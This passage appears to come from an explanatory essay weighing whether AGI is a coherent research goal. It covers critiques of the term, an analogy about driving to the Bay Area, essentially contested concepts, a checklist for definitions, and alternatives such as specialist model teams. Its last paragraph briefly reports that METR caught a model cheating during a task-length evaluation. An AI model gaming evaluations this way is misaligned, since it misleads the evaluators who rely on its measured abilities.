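If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This fallback is weaker, because an arms manufacturer, a hospital and a social media company could all endorse it, so it invites the illusion of consensus at least as much as AGI does. They argue that researchers already know how to study whether a technology meets its users' needs, and that democratic debate can settle what counts as a benefit.

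### Who gains from the word

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial or ideological interests of the people who offer them, and that the promise of AGI helps executives avoid accountability. Their best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. His argument uses an undefined machine with no arrival date to justify measurable emissions today. Hanna and Bender think similar promises helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that people who warn of extinction help to reinforce the same picture of an all-powerful AI as the people selling it.

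A word can benefit the people who use it and still mean something. Drug companies profit from the word "cure", for example, and some patients do recover. Hanna and Bender give a good reason not to let companies judge their own claims, but this doesn't make the claims empty. They also describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words. That describes how developers train the models better than what the models can now do, which includes proving theorems and completing freelance projects.

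Gary Marcus has criticised language models for years but doesn't object to AGI as such. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, published in October 2025, he argued that it was the wrong goal for the near term. He wanted companies to concentrate on tools for particular problems, such as Waymo's driverless cars and some of Google DeepMind's work. General chatbots make things up, and he cited a study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilot projects got little or no return. On the same day he put his name to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so he evidently thinks the goal is worth defining even if companies shouldn't pursue it yet.

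His argument from reliability still carries some weight, since none of the general models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees. But specialised tools look less like the faster route than they did a year ago. Fable 5.2 does freelance design work, solves problems about black holes and writes computer-checked proofs, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. A general model can also use specialised tools. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model that is mediocre at chess could download a chess engine and play superbly. Marcus's advice seems soundest for jobs like driving, where a single mistake can kill someone and the task changes little from day to day.

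### Setting off for the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared pursuing AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. People dispute the area's borders, but only once they are near it. Someone setting off from Chicago doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz is part of it.

An earlier forum post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes the same argument using the analogy of a holiday in New York. Friends who live far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets. As the trip approaches, they argue about whether to go to Brooklyn or Broadway, then about which show to see and which seats to book. The post concludes that AGI must be close because people now disagree widely about whether it is here.

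One reader objected that heavy disagreement about what AGI will look like doesn't show that it is near, since people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like. Another thought both ideas were too poorly specified for anyone to sensibly give either a probability.

The joke shows a gap in the argument that disagreement is a sign AGI is near. A tourist in Times Square knows where she is because she can see it, whatever her friends are arguing about. Disagreement is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely when AGI is near than when the idea is empty. Suppose loud disagreement is 90% likely if AGI is near and 75% likely if the idea is empty, and someone starts out thinking the two equally probable. Hearing the disagreement should raise her estimate that AGI is near from 50% to about 55%. People have disagreed about AGI from the start. Gubrud and Goertzel meant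 different things by it when no machine was close, and the argument has grown louder partly because much more money now depends on it.

A third possibility is that researchers who seem to share a goal actually have different ones, and discover this only after working together for some time. Suppose two friends in New York agree to drive out West, and in Wyoming they discover that one meant Seattle and the other San Diego. As in Irving's comparison, the argument starts late, but these friends had different destinations all along and now need different roads.

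Several kinds of evidence could show whether AGI is an empty idea or just one with unclear borders. One is whether nearly everyone would accept some machine, even an imaginary one, as an example, just as people who disagree about the Bay Area's exact borders agree that it includes San Francisco. A robot that could learn any job as quickly as a person, and then do it as well as the best expert, would satisfy almost every definition except those that require consciousness or a copy of human thought.

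Forecasts offer weak evidence that the rival definitions of AGI lie close to one another. If they do, the dates people expect for them should converge as those dates approach. The gap between the forecast dates for Metaculus's easier and harder versions of AGI did shrink, from 12 years in 2022 to about three in 2026. This evidence is weak because the easier version's date has been stuck for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

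The most useful test of a disputed goal is whether progress by one definition is also progress by the others. Until recently it mostly was, which is why Epoch AI can fit many benchmarks to a single scale. There are now signs that this is changing. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on that scale but are 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own office work. Progress by some definitions was never progress by others, since a slow copy of a human brain and a team of fixed specialist programs satisfy almost opposite sets of definitions. A laboratory would hire neuroscientists and buy scanners to build the brain copy, but not to build the team of programs.

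The drive out West therefore seems the best comparison for AGI, which once gave researchers a shared direction. But Toner thinks the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

### Arguments that evidence can't end

Some disputes about a word continue even though nobody is confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher Gallie (1956) called concepts like art and democracy essentially contested, because disputes about their proper use never end. In his opening example, people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera, which is pigment usually mixed with egg yolk. A chemist can settle that, because both sides know what "painted in oils" means, but can't settle whether the picture is a work of art.

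A disputed concept counts as essentially contested only if it matters to people, is complex enough for reasonable people to weigh its parts differently, and stays open to revision, according to *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026). The people who dispute it must also know that they disagree, and each side must claim to be faithful to the same original example. Bowker distinguishes such concepts from vague ones, which people can fix by being more precise, whereas imposing a single definition on an essentially contested concept only makes it poorer.

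Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of these features but doesn't decide whether the rivals share an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but not everyone accepts it. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention people, and LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. Without a shared example, "AGI" may be one word for several concepts, like "bank".

One way to test whether AGI is a contested concept or an ambiguous word is to give each meaning its own name and see what people still argue about. Suppose one person says that Astra can't do most jobs and another says that it can attempt any written task. If each accepts the other's claim, they only seemed to disagree because they used the same word for different things. Separate words wouldn't settle arguments about democracy, because people disagree about how to run a country. With AGI, they would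 remove much of the dispute, but people would still compete for the famous name and disagree about which kind of machine is most worth building. So AGI seems to be partly a contested concept and partly an ambiguous word, and separate names can fix the ambiguity.

### A procedure for judging claims

Aguilera Briones proposes that people should judge the definitions before they judge the machines. The procedure gives each definition a mark of low, partial or high on five questions:

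- Could independent testers apply it and get the same answer?
- Does it require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust to suit the machine?
- Does it say whether the machine must act on its own?
- Does it say exactly whom or what the machine has to match?
- Does it keep the same meaning over time?

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
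| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten domains of a well-educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The marks don't add up to a total. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. For the Charter, a company with a financial interest wrote the definition and could gain from either an early or a late verdict, and nobody is responsible for certifying it. Aguilera Briones warns against inferring bad faith from this, since a definition isn't wrong just because its author benefits.

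The audit is meant mainly for governments that adopt definitions written elsewhere. The nineteen countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.1% of the world's investment in AI, though they produce 6.6% of the world's economic output, and they rarely write the most widely used benchmarks. They could still examine a foreign definition, dispute it, and refuse later changes to it. This work requires analysts but not huge data centres.

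The procedure can show that a claim is incomplete. For example, anyone who says that AI already outperforms educated adults has to say at which tasks, and who chose them. But it can't be used to choose between two good definitions. The definitions in the last two rows of the table have identical marks, yet a machine that learns new games very quickly and forgets them overnight could meet one and not the other. Aguilera Briones accepts this limit. Someone who finds the stricter definitions too strict is making a legitimate argument about which definition should have authority, and the procedure only makes that argument explicit.

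The marks also depend on what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones wanted one that could support a public verdict. A government that wanted an early warning would tolerate more false alarms, and might prefer a definition that scores badly on this checklist. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the marking, so we don't yet know whether other people would give the same marks. The checklist is useful for helping two people find out why they disagree, but it probably won't resolve their disagreement.

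### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Another response is to choose a different goal. Goldfeder and colleagues, who think human intelligence is specialised, propose superhuman adaptable intelligence. This is AI that can learn to do any human task better than people do, as well as useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure such an AI by how quickly it learns.

They also say that any goal must be feasible, consistent with its own description, and assessable. They think OpenAI's Charter fails the last requirement because testers would have to keep adding tasks to their list.

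The proposed replacement removes some difficulties. It isn't presented as general, so critics can't object that it lacks generality. The system doesn't need every skill at once, which makes the goal more feasible, and the goal is no longer limited to the range of human abilities.

Measuring how fast a system learns still requires a list of tasks, and the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. It also depends on how they combine the learning times, just as an overall test score depends on how they combine individual scores. Suppose system A learns nine tasks in an hour each and a tenth task in 1,000 hours, while system B needs 20 hours for every task. A is twenty times faster than B on nine of the ten tasks, but its average time is about 101 hours, roughly five times B's.

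Speed also depends on what the system already knows. A program already trained on chess needs no time to learn it, which is why Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge and experience. "Better than people" could mean better than the average person or the best one. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined which tasks are useful, and they consider this largely separate from their argument. But if "useful" means economically valuable, their goal is fairly close to the Charter's, with learning added.

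### Teams of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the goal of a single general machine with "societies" of small models, each specialized in one field, and another small model to coordinate them. If a company asks about a disrupted delivery, the coordinator sends parts of the question to a weather model, one with the company's shipment data, and one trained on contract law, then combines their answers. Only the relevant models run, which saves energy, and the company can replace the legal model without retraining the rest.

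They would choose the model *M* that maximises

$$\frac{P(M)}{E(M) + \lambda\, C(M)}$$

where *P* is performance in the field, *E* is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, *C* is its cost, and λ (lambda) reflects the conditions in which people will use it. Taken literally, this can favour bad models. One that scores 90 with a denominator of 10 gets 9, while one that scores 40 with a denominator of 2 gets 20. Belova and colleagues say elsewhere that a model should reach expert level in its field, so the formula needs that as a minimum before it compares costs.

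This goal makes the expert models much easier to verify. Lawyers can test a legal model on legal questions because they know roughly what a competent answer looks like. The coordinator is harder to test because it has to interpret whatever a user asks, divide the question sensibly, and detect when the expert models contradict each other or when none of them is suitable. This requires breadth, so evaluators still have to decide which tasks to test, but only for the coordinator.

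Belova and colleagues also expect their societies to approach "the breadth of AGI" as people add more experts. To measure that progress, they would have to say how broad AGI is. Like any team of specialists, a large enough society might count as an AGI under a definition based on paid work but not under one based on learning.

### Goals defined by effects

Transformative AI usually means AI that fundamentally changes society. The definition depends only on the AI's effects on the world, so using it doesn't require deciding whether the AI is intelligent, conscious or a single system.

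However, people still have to decide how much change is enough. Some forecasters ask whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year. Narayanan and Kapoor note that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, so it would not have met this threshold. Toner reports that some people who have thought hard about the subject expect huge changes that economic statistics might not show. She suggests other measures, such as whether civilisation's energy output is growing tenfold every year.

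An AI system's effects also depend on much more than the system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note, for example, that however capable an AI is, it can't fully replace a medical researcher, because society won't let AI systems run large experiments on people as they see fit. As with the Charter's definition, people can therefore judge only afterwards whether a system qualifies as AGI, which doesn't help an engineer decide what to build next.

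Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which mixes the two approaches. His description includes abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing "extremely good novels", and actions in the world, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this combines properties of the system with what people allow it to do. Testers could check many of the abilities in advance, which is an advantage over transformative AI. But people will argue over which novels are "extremely good", just as they argue over what counts as a "work of art".

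People worried about catastrophe sometimes use a different kind of effect. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post, discusses a "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. Losing that ability matters more than whether a machine can build a model car. But the ability may fade gradually rather than on a particular day, and people might recognise the point only after passing it.

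### Named aims

The remaining option is to name exactly what one wants. Protein structure prediction shows how well this can work. Since 1994, the organisers of a regular contest have asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. Everyone knows what a good prediction is, so when AlphaFold did extremely well in 2020, few people argued about whether it had succeeded. People could still argue about how much it would help medicine, since knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug.

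Toner wants people who expect a dramatic change to name the milestone that would cause it. Her suggestions include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips, and AI that is conscious. These are clearer than AGI, but some share its problems. Comparing a machine's adaptability with a person's again raises the question of which person, and nobody knows how to test for consciousness. Self-sufficiency is easier to check in principle, because one could see whether the power stations and chip factories kept running without human workers.

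Toner recommends that people who only mean that AI has a long way to go either say so or use "superintelligence", which she thinks is still distant enough to indicate a direction. By her reasoning, that word will become as unhelpful as "AGI" once machines get close to superintelligence. A reader of her essay thought misleading definitions of the word were already appearing.

Specific goals also have a drawback, because researchers tend to choose ones they can score. A contest for predicting protein shapes is much easier to organise than one for judging which diseases to study. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' demand for specific goals could therefore worsen the goal lottery they warn about, unless funders deliberately support some goals that are hard to measure.

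Specific aims also tell us little about what else a broad system might do. For example, METR set out to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and caught it cheating. People who assess risks therefore still need to ask how broad a system's abilities are, even if breadth is nobody's goal.
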